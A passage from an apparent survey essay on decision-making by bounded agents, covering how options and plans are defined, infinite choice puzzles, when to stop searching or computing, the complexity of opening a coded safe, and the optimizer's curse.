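Schwarz finds that his conditions conflict even without any difficult calculation. He borrows Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind. The marksman controls thousands of settings of his joints, so Cover requires thousands of options. The description "aim at the target" fits too many of them. Giving the exact force in each joint would pick out one, but the marksman has no idea that he is choosing it. He would not be irrational if he failed to win a prize for producing a particular combination of forces. Replacing acts with decisions doesn't help, because "decide to hit the target" is just as vague, and he could even be unsure what he had decided.

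Schwarz's solution is to extend the set of things to which the agent assigns probabilities. Each internal command X that could control the agent's behaviour gets a label, X\*, which entails nothing about the world, so the agent can be certain that it has chosen X\* without being certain of any fact about its surroundings. The agent chooses among these labels, which Schwarz calls "virtual" options, and learns from experience what tends to follow each one. Suppose a robot chooses X\* to move left, but the floor may be slippery or a glass wall may block the way. It might give probability 0.8 to moving left and 0.2 to staying put. If moving left is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, X\* has an expected utility of 8. If the robot learns that the floor is slippery and lowers the probability of moving left to 0.5, the expected utility falls to 5.

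On this account, an agent facing the safe has one virtual option for each sequence of key presses, and "enter the right number" is not among them. The demon remains a problem. Suppose an agent suspects that a demon will strike it down if it is about to decide to turn left. Given that the agent decides to turn left, the probability of such a demon is 0, since the demon would have prevented the decision. The calculation therefore ignores the danger, although the danger seems a good reason not to turn left. Schwarz is inclined to restrict decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions, but admits that this may exclude even agents that only suspect a demon.

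### Single acts and whole plans

Many choices take time to carry out, and how one divides them into options can change what one should do. Hedden discusses a professor who must accept or decline an invitation to write an article. Suppose accepting and writing it is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. She thinks that if she accepts, she has only a 10 per cent chance of writing it. If her options are "accept" and "decline", accepting is worth 1 and she should decline. If "accept and write" is also an option, she should do that. Hedden avoids the contradiction by counting only the decisions she can make now as options. Even if she can decide to accept and write, she does not expect to write the article, so she should decline.

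Pollock's *Against Optimality*, a paper about machines that must plan for themselves, such as planetary rovers, argues that an agent often has to choose a whole plan at once. Suppose a truck has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Each delivery is worth 100, each trip costs 10, and carrying both loads together adds an expected cost of 40 because it may damage the springs. A trip with either load alone is worth 90, and a trip with both is worth 200 − 10 − 40 = 150, so an agent that compares single trips will carry both. Two separate trips are worth 180 in total, so taking the gold by itself is a good act, but only because it belongs to a good plan.

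The cases of the professor and the truck driver need not conflict, because the value of deciding on a plan depends partly on the chance that the agent will carry it out. That chance is high for the driver and low for the professor.

### Pollock's argument that no plan is best

If choices are between plans, one might simply apply expected utility theory to plans and look for the best one. Pollock argues that this fails:

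1. Rational choices are between plans.
2. A plan is acceptable only if no competing plan has a higher expected value.
3. Almost any plan has a competitor with a higher expected value, which one can construct by adding a useful step to a worse plan.
4. Therefore almost no plan is acceptable.

Two plans compete, in Pollock's sense, if carrying out both is worth less than carrying out one of them alone. In his example, an office robot has to copy a document and deliver it to either of two offices. Suppose the delivery is worth 12 and costs 2 for office 1 and 3 for office 2, so the plans are worth 10 and 9. Delivering to both is worth only 12 − 2 − 3 = 7, so the plans compete, and office 1 seems the better choice. But suppose recharging the battery is worth 5. Delivering to office 2 and then recharging is worth 14, which beats delivering to office 1 alone. Delivering to office 1 and then recharging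 is worth 15, which is better still. Adding another useful errand to the office 2 plan puts it ahead again, and so on.

Pollock rejects the second premise because it would be absurd if the robot could not rationally deliver the document at all. He also objects to saving the premise by forbidding the addition of unrelated steps, such as recharging the battery, which has nothing to do with where the document goes. He argues that this rule would also forbid the plan of making two trips, which combines two unrelated errands.

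A more promising defence is to hold the robot's other errands fixed while comparing the offices. Office 1 is then better by 1, whether or not the robot also recharges. This defence gives up the simple comparison of plans by their expected values, and Pollock's own theory does something very similar.

The third premise also requires an unlimited number of useful steps. If a robot can perform only a thousand actions in its life, and each action and observation can take only finitely many forms, then it has finitely many complete plans, and at least one has the highest expected value.

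### Plans for every situation

Pollock calls a plan that covers the whole of an agent's remaining existence a universal plan. One cannot add a step to such a plan, so his argument does not apply to it, and he accepts that one can meaningfully compare the expected values of universal plans. He objects that no realistic agent could construct a good one. An agent that distinguishes situations by only 300 yes-or-no properties has 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) situations to plan for, which is also the number of possible numbers for the safe. With only two possible actions in each situation, there would be 2 to the power 2³⁰⁰ universal plans.

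A universal plan need not list every situation separately, because a rule such as "recharge if the battery is low" covers a vast number of them. Pollock thinks it preposterous that such rules would be enough for an agent in the real world, but he does not prove that they would fall short. The same large numbers arise in theories where an agent chooses one policy for all situations, including those in which others predict its choice.

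A puzzle of Pollock's shows how fast the number of options can grow and how little that number sometimes matters. There are 300 numbered blocks on a table and a button for each. Pushing a button costs the agent 2 dollars and makes a robot arm try to remove that block, and the agent earns 100 dollars if the arm succeeds. Each block has a 0.5 chance of being greasy, and nobody can see which ones are. The arm always lifts a clean block but lifts a greasy one with probability 0.1. The agent has 300 turns in which to push a button or do nothing, and between turns it may pay 1 dollar to see which blocks are still on the table.

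Each block is either on or off the table and either greasy or clean, so there are 2⁶⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, possible situations. Yet everyone Pollock asked quickly found the best plan, which is to push each button once and never look. The calculation is short:

- The first push on a block removes it with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. It is therefore worth 55 − 2 = 53 dollars.
- A block that is still there after a push must be greasy. Another push on it is worth 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8 dollars.
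- No turn is ever worth more than 53 dollars, so no plan can be worth more than 300 × 53 = 15,900 dollars. Pushing each button once achieves this.

Pollock surveyed the planning programs of the time and found that none could solve the puzzle. He takes the puzzle to show that a planner need only consider the situations its own plan might lead to. The puzzle also shows that an agent can sometimes find a best plan even among an enormous number of alternatives. The agent can prove that a plan is best without examining the others by finding a limit that no plan exceeds and showing that this plan reaches it. That is easy here because the blocks do not affect one another.

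### Improving one master plan

Pollock's alternative, which he calls "locally global planning", begins with the agent's master plan. This combines all the plans the agent has adopted but not yet carried out. It is much smaller than a universal plan. If an agent has adopted thirty plans of ten steps each, its master plan contains 300 instructions, each applying under some condition. A universal plan would need an instruction for each of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of those conditions.

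The agent improves its master plan M by making changes. A change C may add smaller plans, remove them, or do both at once. Its marginal expected value is the difference it makes:

MEV(C, M) = EV(M after C) − EV(M)

The change is rational if and only if this number is positive. The office robot starts with an empty plan. Adding the delivery to office 1 raises the plan's value by 10, and adding the recharge raises it by another 5. Switching the delivery to office 2 would lower the value by 1, so the robot keeps the delivery to office 1. The competing plans that made every plan unacceptable are now a series of possible improvements, and the robot can act at any point in the series.

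Pollock distinguishes this from satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting any option that reaches a set threshold. Suppose a truck driver has thought only of taking both loads in one trip, which is worth 150. With a threshold of 160, a satisficer rejects this plan even if the alternative is to do nothing. With a threshold of 140, it accepts the plan and keeps it even after discovering that two trips would be worth 180. Pollock's agent adopts the plan worth 150 and replaces it when it finds a better one. His rule does not specify how long to keep looking; that depends on how much time and effort the search takes.

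An agent that improves its plan step by step can get stuck. Suppose the driver plans a single trip and considers changing one thing at a time. Replacing it with a trip for only the gold or only the silver lowers the value from 150 to 90. Keeping the combined trip and adding a separate one for the gold lowers the value by 10, because the extra trip gains nothing. Every small change makes the plan worse, even though a plan worth 180 exists.

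Pollock noticed this problem, so he allows changes that remove one plan and add two others together. That change is worth 30, so his driver makes it. But a planner that considers changing at most three plans at once will get stuck wherever the only improvement requires changing four. If the planner considers every possible change, including replacing the whole master plan, it cannot get permanently stuck, but then it is searching through all master plans again.

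How serious this problem is depends on how much the plans interact. If a master plan's value were the sum of its parts' values, the agent could never get stuck, because adding each part with a positive value would lead to the best plan. Pollock argues that an agent should presume that values are additive unless it has reason to think otherwise. He also assumes that the agent can usually detect the exceptions and repair them without planning from scratch, though he only sketches how.

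The safe is the worst case for this method, because changing one digit of a wrong number almost always gives another wrong number. Nothing indicates whether the agent is getting closer, so changing a guess one digit at a time is no better than trying numbers at random.

### Infinite sets and Satan's Apple

Even an agent that accepts only improvements can end up worse off if there are infinitely many of them. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a puzzle of this kind called Satan's Apple. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve decides whether to take each piece in turn. She can take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She spends half a minute on the first decision, a quarter of a minute on the second and so on, so she finishes within a minute.

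Suppose the first piece is worth ½, the second ¼, the third ⅛ and so on, and expulsion is worth −100. Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, she has a good reason to take each one, because it gives her a little more apple and can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. Taking the first ten gives her about 0.999, and each further piece brings her closer to 1, but if she takes them all she is expelled and gets 1 − 100 = −99.

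*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes a general pattern in which each choice in a sequence seems reasonable and the values of the choices approach a limit, but the final choice that the sequence approaches is worth much less than that limit. The result is similar for someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. Eve's preferences have no defect as obvious as this cycle.

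Arntzenius and colleagues argue that if Eve can bind herself in advance, she should commit to some finite number of pieces. No finite number is best, since one more piece is always better, but a large one gets her nearly all the apple. If she cannot bind herself, the standard theory leads her to disaster through a series of individually reasonable choices. They argue that this kind of result does not count against a decision rule if it happens only to agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that one should reject it.

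A bounded agent cannot make infinitely many decisions in a minute, so it does not face this disaster. The lack of a best commitment is a more ordinary problem, because it can occur in a single choice. In *The Number Choosing Game*, an online essay, an agent names a number below 100 and receives that much utility. Naming 99.9 is better than naming 99, and 99.99 is better still, so whatever number the agent names, it could have named a better one.

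A natural reply is that the agent need only come within some margin ε of the upper bound. Eve comes within ε of 1 if she takes k pieces, where 2⁻ᵏ is at most ε. Ten pieces are enough for a margin of 0.001, and twenty for one in a million. No other option is better than the one chosen this way by more than ε.

This is a sensible standard, but there is no best margin either, because a smaller one is always better if extra precision has no downside. The margin has to depend on something outside the puzzle, such as the time it takes to name more digits. *The Number Choosing Game* accepts that an agent with a finite lifetime would have a best balance between speaking time and utility.

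The reply fails if utility has no upper bound. Suppose the agent can name any finite number and receive that much utility. No finite number is within any finite margin of infinity. *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, another online essay, objects to calling an agent rational if it stops at some arbitrary point, because an agent that stops at 999 would then count as perfectly rational even though it could have had a million.

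Requiring every agent's utilities to have an upper bound would avoid this case. One argument for that requirement is that an agent with unbounded utilities will accept an infinite series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that such betting arguments fail when there are infinitely many bets, so reasonable utilities may be unbounded.

Settling for an option close to the best doesn't help with the safe either, because only the right number comes within 0.5 of the best.

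### Small worlds and unforeseen options

In practice, agents simplify a problem before looking for the best option. Savage called the simplified problem a small world. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he considered the idea that a person makes one decision about how to live in every possible circumstance, and rejected it because no one could do this. A walker deciding whether to take an umbrella uses a small world with two states, rain and no rain. Each state covers countless possibilities, such as who might be waiting at her destination. "Staying dry" is not a final outcome, because its value depends on what she does next.

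The best option in a small world may not be best in a larger one. Pollock imagines a delivery vehicle with a low battery. If it considers only whether to recharge before or after a delivery, recharging first may be best. But suppose it also considers where to recharge. The cheapest station is across town from the delivery address, and the vehicle has other work near the station that would take up the rest of the afternoon. Delivering first may then be better. Reasoning within a small world leads to the right choice only if its probabilities and utilities accurately reflect the larger problem, and an agent that cannot analyse the larger problem cannot fully check whether they do.

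In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2026) studies small worlds that grow. A decision tree shows an agent's choices and the chance events that may affect them, with an outcome at the end of each branch. The agent works backwards from the outcomes, taking an average at each chance event and the highest value at each choice. If the tree is too large, the agent cuts off some branches and replaces each with a "subjective evaluation", an estimate of what the missing part is worth. Chess players do this when they look a few moves ahead and judge the resulting position. Some game-playing programs have made such estimates by averaging the results of many random continuations.

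A tree may also turn out to have branches nobody had thought of. Hammond calls adding them enlivenment. His example is Homer's story of Odysseus and the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. The sorceress Kirke tells Odysseus about the danger and then about ways to avoid it. Suppose that arriving home early is worth 8, arriving late is worth 5, hearing the Sirens and arriving early is worth 10, and dying is worth −100.

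| What the sailor knows | Best option in that model | Its value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| The short route passes an island and the detour takes longer | Take the short route | 8 |
| Sirens on the island lure every sailor who hears them to his death | Take the detour | 5 |
| Wax in the crew's ears will block out the singing | Take the short route with wax | 8 |
| The crew can tie Odysseus to the mast and leave his ears open | Tie him up and let him listen | 10 |

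Each model has a clear best option, but the sailors who used the first model died. Whether they had a better option on the short route depends on the theory of options. On Hedden's conditions, stopping their ears with wax was not an option for sailors who had never thought of it, because they had no belief that they could do it. On Schwarz's account it was an option, since they would have done it if their beliefs had been suitably different, but they had no idea that it would do any good.

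An agent can make some allowance for possibilities it has not thought of, even though it cannot list them. Hammond does this by adding a chance event to a branch of the tree, after which either the original branch continues or something else happens. Suppose a cautious sailor who has never heard of the Sirens assigns a probability of 0.1 to unforeseen trouble near the island and values such trouble at −30 on average. The short route is then worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 30 = 4.2, so he takes the detour, which is worth 5. Hammond suggests that such reasoning may help justify precautions against actions with irreversible effects.

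The weakness is that the answer depends on numbers the sailor has little basis for choosing. If he had given unforeseen trouble a probability of 0.05, the short route would have been worth 6.1 and he would have taken it. Hammond acknowledges that a full account of rationality would need some justification for such estimates. His theory also does not cover possibilities the agent has made no allowance for.

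When a new possibility appears, Hammond keeps the old probabilities in the same proportions, a principle that the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø call "reverse Bayesianism". If a sailor expected fair weather with probability 0.6 and a storm with probability 0.4, and he now gives 0.1 to a third possibility, the others become 0.54 and 0.36. Keeping the proportions is not always sensible, because a new possibility can also explain old evidence. A sailor who had blamed storms for the ships lost near the island should think storms less common there once he learns about the Sirens.

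Hammond also argues that satisficing applies better to the choice of a model than to the choice of an act. The agent should settle for a model with a reasonable amount of detail and then choose the best option within it. After each decision, the agent discards the branches it can no longer reach, which frees time to add detail to the rest before it chooses again.

Even experts sometimes fail to do this. In a 2006 game against the program Deep Fritz, the world chess champion, Vladimir Kramnik, moved his queen and allowed checkmate on the next move. He said afterwards that he had first calculated this line of play five moves earlier and had rechecked it after every move. Hammond thinks Kramnik had become so attached to his earlier plan that he failed to update his picture of the game. An agent that leaves most of its master plan intact, as Pollock recommends, risks the same mistake.

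## How long to search a large set of options

Pollock's agent adopts a better plan whenever it finds one, but his rule doesn't specify when it should stop looking. Herbert Simon wanted the "least-cost or best-return decision, net of computational costs", as quoted in *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning* (Greenwald and Zilberstein, 2003). One way to make Simon's goal precise is to treat each computation as an act that uses resources and has an expected benefit.

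### The value of a computation

A computation improves a choice only if its result might change that choice. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald (1991), in *Principles of Metareasoning*, accordingly defined its value as:

expected value of the best option afterwards − value of the best option now − cost

"Best" means the highest expected utility given what the agent knows at the time. In the pi bet, learning the digit is worth 0.2 before subtracting the cost of calculating it. If the sure payment were 0.99 instead of 0.6, learning the digit would raise the expected value only from 0.99 to ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.99 = 0.995, so the calculation would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 0.005.

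Most thinking takes many steps. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) models it as a series of decisions in which the agent either does another computation, which deducts c from its payoff, or stops and takes the option that looks best. The paper proves that the best policy performs at most V/c computations on average, where V is how much the agent would gain from learning every option's value with no deduction. In the pi bet V is 0.2, so if each step deducts 0.001, the best policy averages at most 200 steps.

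Hay and colleagues show that an agent often stops too early if it stops as soon as no single computation is worth running by itself. In one of their examples, the first option succeeds half the time. The second succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability, and the agent can run simulated trials of it. Suppose success is worth 1, each trial subtracts 0.001, and the first trial fails. The estimated chance of success for the second option falls to 4/9, so the agent now prefers the first. One more trial cannot improve the choice, because a success would only bring the estimate back to ½, level with the first option. But two more successes would raise it to 5/9. If the agent plans to run one trial and then another if that one succeeds, it gains 1/81, or about 0.012, before subtracting for an average of 1.44 trials, so it should continue.

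### Satisficing and Weitzman's rule

Simon's satisficer can adjust its threshold, or aspiration level, as it searches. It raises the level if good options turn up easily and lowers it if they don't. This method doesn't require a list of all the options, but it doesn't specify what the level should be.

The economist Martin Weitzman derived a level from the cost of looking in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). In his model each option is a closed box. The agent knows how likely each box is to contain each value, pays to open boxes, and finally takes the contents of one open box. Every box has a reservation value z, at which the expected gain from opening it exactly equals the cost c:

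E[max(X − z, 0)] = c

Here X is the unknown value in the box. The agent should open the unopened box with the highest reservation value next, and stop when the best value it has found is at least as high as the reservation value of every unopened box. Weitzman proved that no other policy does better on average.

Suppose the supply of options is endless, their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and examining each one reduces the agent's net gain by 0.005. A new option beats z with probability 1 − z, and by an average of (1 − z)/2 when it does. The equation becomes (1 − z)²/2 = 0.005, so z is 0.9 and the agent should take the first option above 0.9.

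| Accept the first option above | Average number of looks | Average value accepted | Average cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.10 | 0.875 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.495 |

In this case the optimal policy is a form of satisficing, with the aspiration level determined by how much effort each look takes. If a fraction p of the options is acceptable, an agent that samples at random needs an average of 1/p looks. The size of the set hardly matters. When one option in ten is good enough, ten looks are enough on average whether there are 2³⁰⁰ options or infinitely many, even if no option is best. The safe is hard to open because p is 2⁻³⁰⁰.

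When options differ, the agent should sometimes look first at one that is worse on average. Suppose box A contains 100 or 50 with equal probability, box B contains 300 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, and each costs 20 to open. Opening only A is worth 75 − 20 = 55, and opening only B is worth 60 − 20 = 40. But the reservation value of A is 60 and that of B is 200, so the agent should open B first. If it finds 300, it can stop without paying to open A. The expected value of opening B first is therefore 84, compared with 80 for opening A first, since an agent that starts with A will always want to open B as well.

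Weitzman's rule gives each box a number that does not depend on the other boxes. This no longer works if the agent may take an option without examining it, as is usual when it is only thinking. The best option to examine first can then depend on the value of an option the agent already knows. In an example from Hay and colleagues, the first option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with both values equally likely in each case. The third has a known value, and examining either uncertain option subtracts 0.2 from the total. If the third option is worth 0, the agent should start with the first, which gives an expected total of 1.05, compared with about 1.01 for starting with the second. If the third option is worth 1, the agent should start with the second, which gives 1.20, compared with about 1.14 for starting with the first.

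These calculations assume a look reveals an option's exact value. With noisy estimates, the option that looks best tends to be worth less than its estimate. The calculations also assume the agent knows the distribution of values. If it doesn't, each look is also evidence about what else is available, and there may be no single level above which it should accept. Suppose either every option is worth 0.5, or half are worth 0.6 and half are worth 1, and each look subtracts 0.05 from the agent's final value. An agent that finds 0.5 should take it, because nothing better exists, but one that finds 0.6 should keep looking, because it will find a 1 after two more looks on average, for an average net value of 0.9.

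Deciding how long to search is harder when the most valuable options are rare. Suppose one option in a million might be worth 100,000, while the rest are worth between 0 and 1. If such options exist, an agent that loses 0.005 with each look should keep searching until it finds one, at an average total loss of 5,000. But even ten thousand unsuccessful looks provide almost no evidence about whether they exist, so how long the agent should search depends mainly on how probable it thought they were at the start.

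An agent with no probability distribution over the options' values can still get a guarantee if the options arrive in random order and it can rank those it has seen. Suppose it cannot go back to an option it has passed. If it lets the first 37 per cent go by and then takes the next one better than all of those, it gets the best option in the whole set about 37 per cent of the time, however large the set. With 2³⁰⁰ options, though, no agent could follow this rule, because it could not see 37 per cent of them.

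### Trying numbers in the safe

Suppose the agent can run the safe's program but cannot read it, and every number is equally likely to be right. Every trial returns 0 until the agent finds the right number, so any search method amounts to working through a list fixed in advance. The right number is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so the search takes about half of 2ⁿ trials on average. If someone chose the number to defeat a particular list, the agent can get the same average by shuffling the list. A quantum computer could find the number in about 2ⁿᐟ² steps, but for 300 bits that is still more than 10⁴⁵.

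Whether to search at all depends on the cost of a trial. Suppose n is 20, walking away pays 0.01, and each trial costs 0.0000015. The first trial has about a one-in-a-million chance of raising the payoff from 0.01 to 1, so by itself it is not worth its cost. But each failure leaves fewer numbers to try, which makes the next trial more valuable. A complete search always opens the safe and costs about 0.79 on average, for a net value of about 0.21, so the agent should keep searching until the safe opens. When n is 300, a complete search is worthwhile only if a trial costs less than about 10⁻⁹⁰, so the agent should walk away at once.

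### How much reading the program could save

An agent that can read the program may find a better method than trial and error. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, there are about 4 × 10³⁰ routes through thirty cities, but the best known algorithms take roughly 2³⁰ steps, or about a billion, ignoring smaller factors. They don't have to check every route separately because many routes share the same parts.

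Whether a comparable saving exists for every safe depends on whether P equals NP. If it does, a polynomial-time method can decide whether the right number begins with any given string of bits. The agent could then find the whole number in 300 questions by asking about one bit at a time. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, according to Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Fortnow, a computer scientist, believes that P and NP differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs in November 2026 of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which concerns calculations that use only additions and multiplications.

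The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is stronger than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause gives three conditions, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and is satisfied if at least one of them holds. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. Researchers have used it to argue that many other problems are hard.

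In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis. A Claude model found the core of the algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) with no human input, and Anthropic has formalized the result in the proof language Lean. The notation 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ means that the exponent divided by n approaches zero as n grows. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the bound for OpenAI's algorithm, which is 2 to the power of a constant times n × log log n / √log n steps, apart from a polynomial factor.

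This fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent at n = 300 would be about 318, which is worse than trying all 2³⁰⁰ possibilities. The exponent would fall to half of n only when n reached 2²⁵⁶. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's paper that the version of the algorithm with the bound above is an exhaustive search until the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. Simpler refutations have followed, including one described in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), and later algorithms may help at smaller sizes.

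To use such an algorithm on the safe, the agent would first have to translate the safe's program into a 3-SAT formula, and the number of variables in that formula grows with the program's running time. If the program takes n² steps, the formula for a safe with n = 300 has about 90,000 variables. An algorithm that took only 2^(m/100) steps for m variables would still need 2⁹⁰⁰ steps. The new result therefore improves on 2ⁿ trials only for very large safes whose programs take little more than n steps. Fortnow explains that, for a similar reason, the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem.

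The safe has exactly one right number, and there is evidence that this doesn't make it easier than a problem with many solutions. *The Complexity of Unique k-SAT* (Calabro, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2006) compared the exponents c in the best running times for formulas with at most one solution and for formulas in general, and proved that the two exponents approach each other as the clauses get longer. The refutation of ETH makes both exponents 0, so this comparison is no longer informative. But an older theorem by Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani still shows that a polynomial-time method for formulas with at most one solution would yield a fast randomized method for all formulas.

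P versus NP and ETH both concern how running times grow with n, so neither can determine how long it takes to open one particular safe. If P equals NP, the fast algorithm might still be too slow to use. If P and NP differ, some programs of this kind are hard, but the one the agent faces may be easy. For any single safe, a very short program opens it at once by printing the right number, but the agent doesn't know which program that is.

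The agent must therefore estimate its chance of finding a shortcut. Suppose it thinks an hour of studying the program has a 0.001 probability of revealing one. Opening the safe is worth 0.99 more than walking away, so the hour of study is worth about 0.001, and the agent should study only if it gives up less than that by doing so. Whether a shortcut exists is a mathematical fact, so the agent is estimating this probability under logical uncertainty too, and it may have little to base the estimate on.

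### Deciding how long to decide

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. The agent has to consider each possible result and work out which option would then be best, and this can be hard even when there are few options. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) studies an agent that knows how some process produces a signal, such as a drug trial's result, and must choose an action after seeing it. Under a standard assumption about hardness, no polynomial-time method always picks the action with the highest expected utility, unless one action is best in every state of the world. This holds even when only two signals are possible.

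Accepting a slightly worse action does not help if the guarantee must cover every signal. Suppose one action yields 10 in state A and 5 in state B, and another yields 5 in A and 10 in B. An agent that always takes the same action, whatever the signal, gets at least half of the best possible payoff. Liu proves that, unless P equals NP, no efficient deterministic method can guarantee even 51 per cent of that payoff after every signal. If the agent only needs to do well on average, and the number of possible signals is not too large, it can get close to the optimum by simulating the process many times.

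The agent must therefore decide how carefully to estimate the value of thinking. That decision also takes thought, as does deciding how much thought to give it, and so on without end. This may be the kind of paradox Savage suspected when he considered allowing for the effort of thinking.

In Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to…* (1991), the agent may be unsure which act is best, which way of choosing an act is best, which way of choosing that way is best, and so on. Lipman showed that, under certain conditions, a theorist can combine all these levels into one description of the agent's uncertainty, so complete that adding another level changes nothing. The theorist can then represent the agent as choosing optimally given that uncertainty, so the regress need not make a theory of limited agents incoherent. But the agent does not calculate with this description or learn from it when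 to stop. Lipman's later model, which derives impossible states from choices, has the same limitation.

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) replied by evaluating the agent's program instead of its individual decisions. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program its machine can run would do better in its environment, counting the time each program takes. The agent's program may simply follow a rule about when to think, without working out that it is bounded-optimal.

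Suppose an agent faces a series of bets on digits of pi. In half of them, it can compute the digit at a cost of 0.05, for a net value of 0.75. In the other half, the digit is too far along to compute. Working out whether a computation is worthwhile costs 0.02.

| Program | Average value |
|---|---|
| Always take the 0.6 | 0.600 |
| Work out each time whether to compute | 0.655 |
| Compute if the position is below a fixed limit | 0.675 |

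The program with the fixed limit does best, although it never calculates how long to run. Hay and colleagues describe a case where a designer can calculate such a rule. An agent chooses between an option with a known success rate and one whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, and can simulate the second. If each simulation reduces the agent's utility by an amount c, and c is 0.001, the best policy never runs more than 247 simulations. The time to calculate the whole policy grows only with the square of 1/c, and the agent can reuse the policy for every choice of this kind.

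Das, who defends bounded optimality as a goal, identifies two problems with it. The definition depends on which tasks the agent can expect, and there is no obvious way to choose them. Finding the best program is also usually intractable, so the designer faces much the same difficulty as the agent did. Russell and Subramanian partly address the second problem with a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, once the tasks are hard enough, it would do at least as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as the best program does on the original machine. They illustrate their results with a simulated mail-sorting machine.

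In the safe example, the bounded-optimal program depends on which problems the environment contains. If it contains only one particular safe, the bounded-optimal program immediately enters the right number. An agent that walks away with 0.01 then counts as mistaken, just as it does under the standard of omniscience. But no short program can have all the answers built in when the environment contains many safes with randomly chosen numbers, so walking away can be optimal. The definition is therefore a sensible guide to a single choice only if someone first decides which other choices to group it with.

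### Generating a few candidates

People seldom search a large set option by option, because a few candidates come to mind at once. *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation* (Morris, Phillips, Huang and Cushman, 2021) reports nine experiments on how this happens, with 3,972 people in the United States. Participants learned which options were valuable in one setting and later chose in a setting where other things mattered. They tended to think of options that had done well before, even when past success was irrelevant to the new choice. They then evaluated these few candidates by the new setting's standard.

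Remembering what worked before takes little effort and narrows a huge set to a few options that a person can examine carefully. It works well when the past and present values of options tend to agree. But if a good option never comes to mind, careful thought about the other candidates cannot recover it.

AI agents can make the opposite mistake and examine far more than a task requires. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, describe an agent that had to replace one icon on a web page with another already in the project. Before changing two lines, it spent several minutes rereading files it had seen many times. They measure such waste as the resources used beyond the minimum needed, divided by that minimum, so an agent that uses five times the minimum scores 4.

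The test used 121 simulated software edits, each with a known lowest-cost sequence of steps that would complete it. The simulation held the agent's ability to make each edit constant and varied only how much the agent looked at first. One policy estimated which files it would need, tried the smallest plausible edit and looked further only if a check failed. This policy and the strongest comparison policy both completed every edit, but this one cost 85 per cent less and opened 92 per cent fewer files. It cost only 16 per cent less than a policy that already adjusted how much it read.

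These figures compare policies in a simulation and do not measure how much real agents waste. Yin and Feng found milder overreading in a smaller trial in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, edited a real software library. The score also uses hindsight, so opening a file that turns out to be irrelevant counts as wasted effort even if the file had a good chance of mattering. Starting small works well in these tasks because an agent can test with little effort whether an edit has succeeded. Without such a check, an agent cannot tell as easily that it has looked at too little.

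## Why the highest estimate among many options is usually too high

Weitzman's rule for when to stop searching assumes that the agent learns the exact value of each option it examines. A bounded agent usually gets only an estimate, and if it takes the option with the highest estimate, it should expect that option to be worth less than estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for each option average zero.

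Suppose three options are each worth 0, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, because picking the highest estimate tends to select an option with a large positive error.

Even when the options differ in value, the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the option it belongs to. This is because the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the best option, which is correct on average, and no option is worth more than the best one. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same result from Jensen's inequality, a standard theorem about averages.

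### How the overestimate grows with the number of options

If n options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation s, the highest estimate is too high on average by s times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Number of options | Average overestimate | Upper bound, s√(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54s | 2.15s |
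| 100 | 2.51s | 3.03s |
| 1,000 | 3.24s | 3.72s |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86s | 5.26s |
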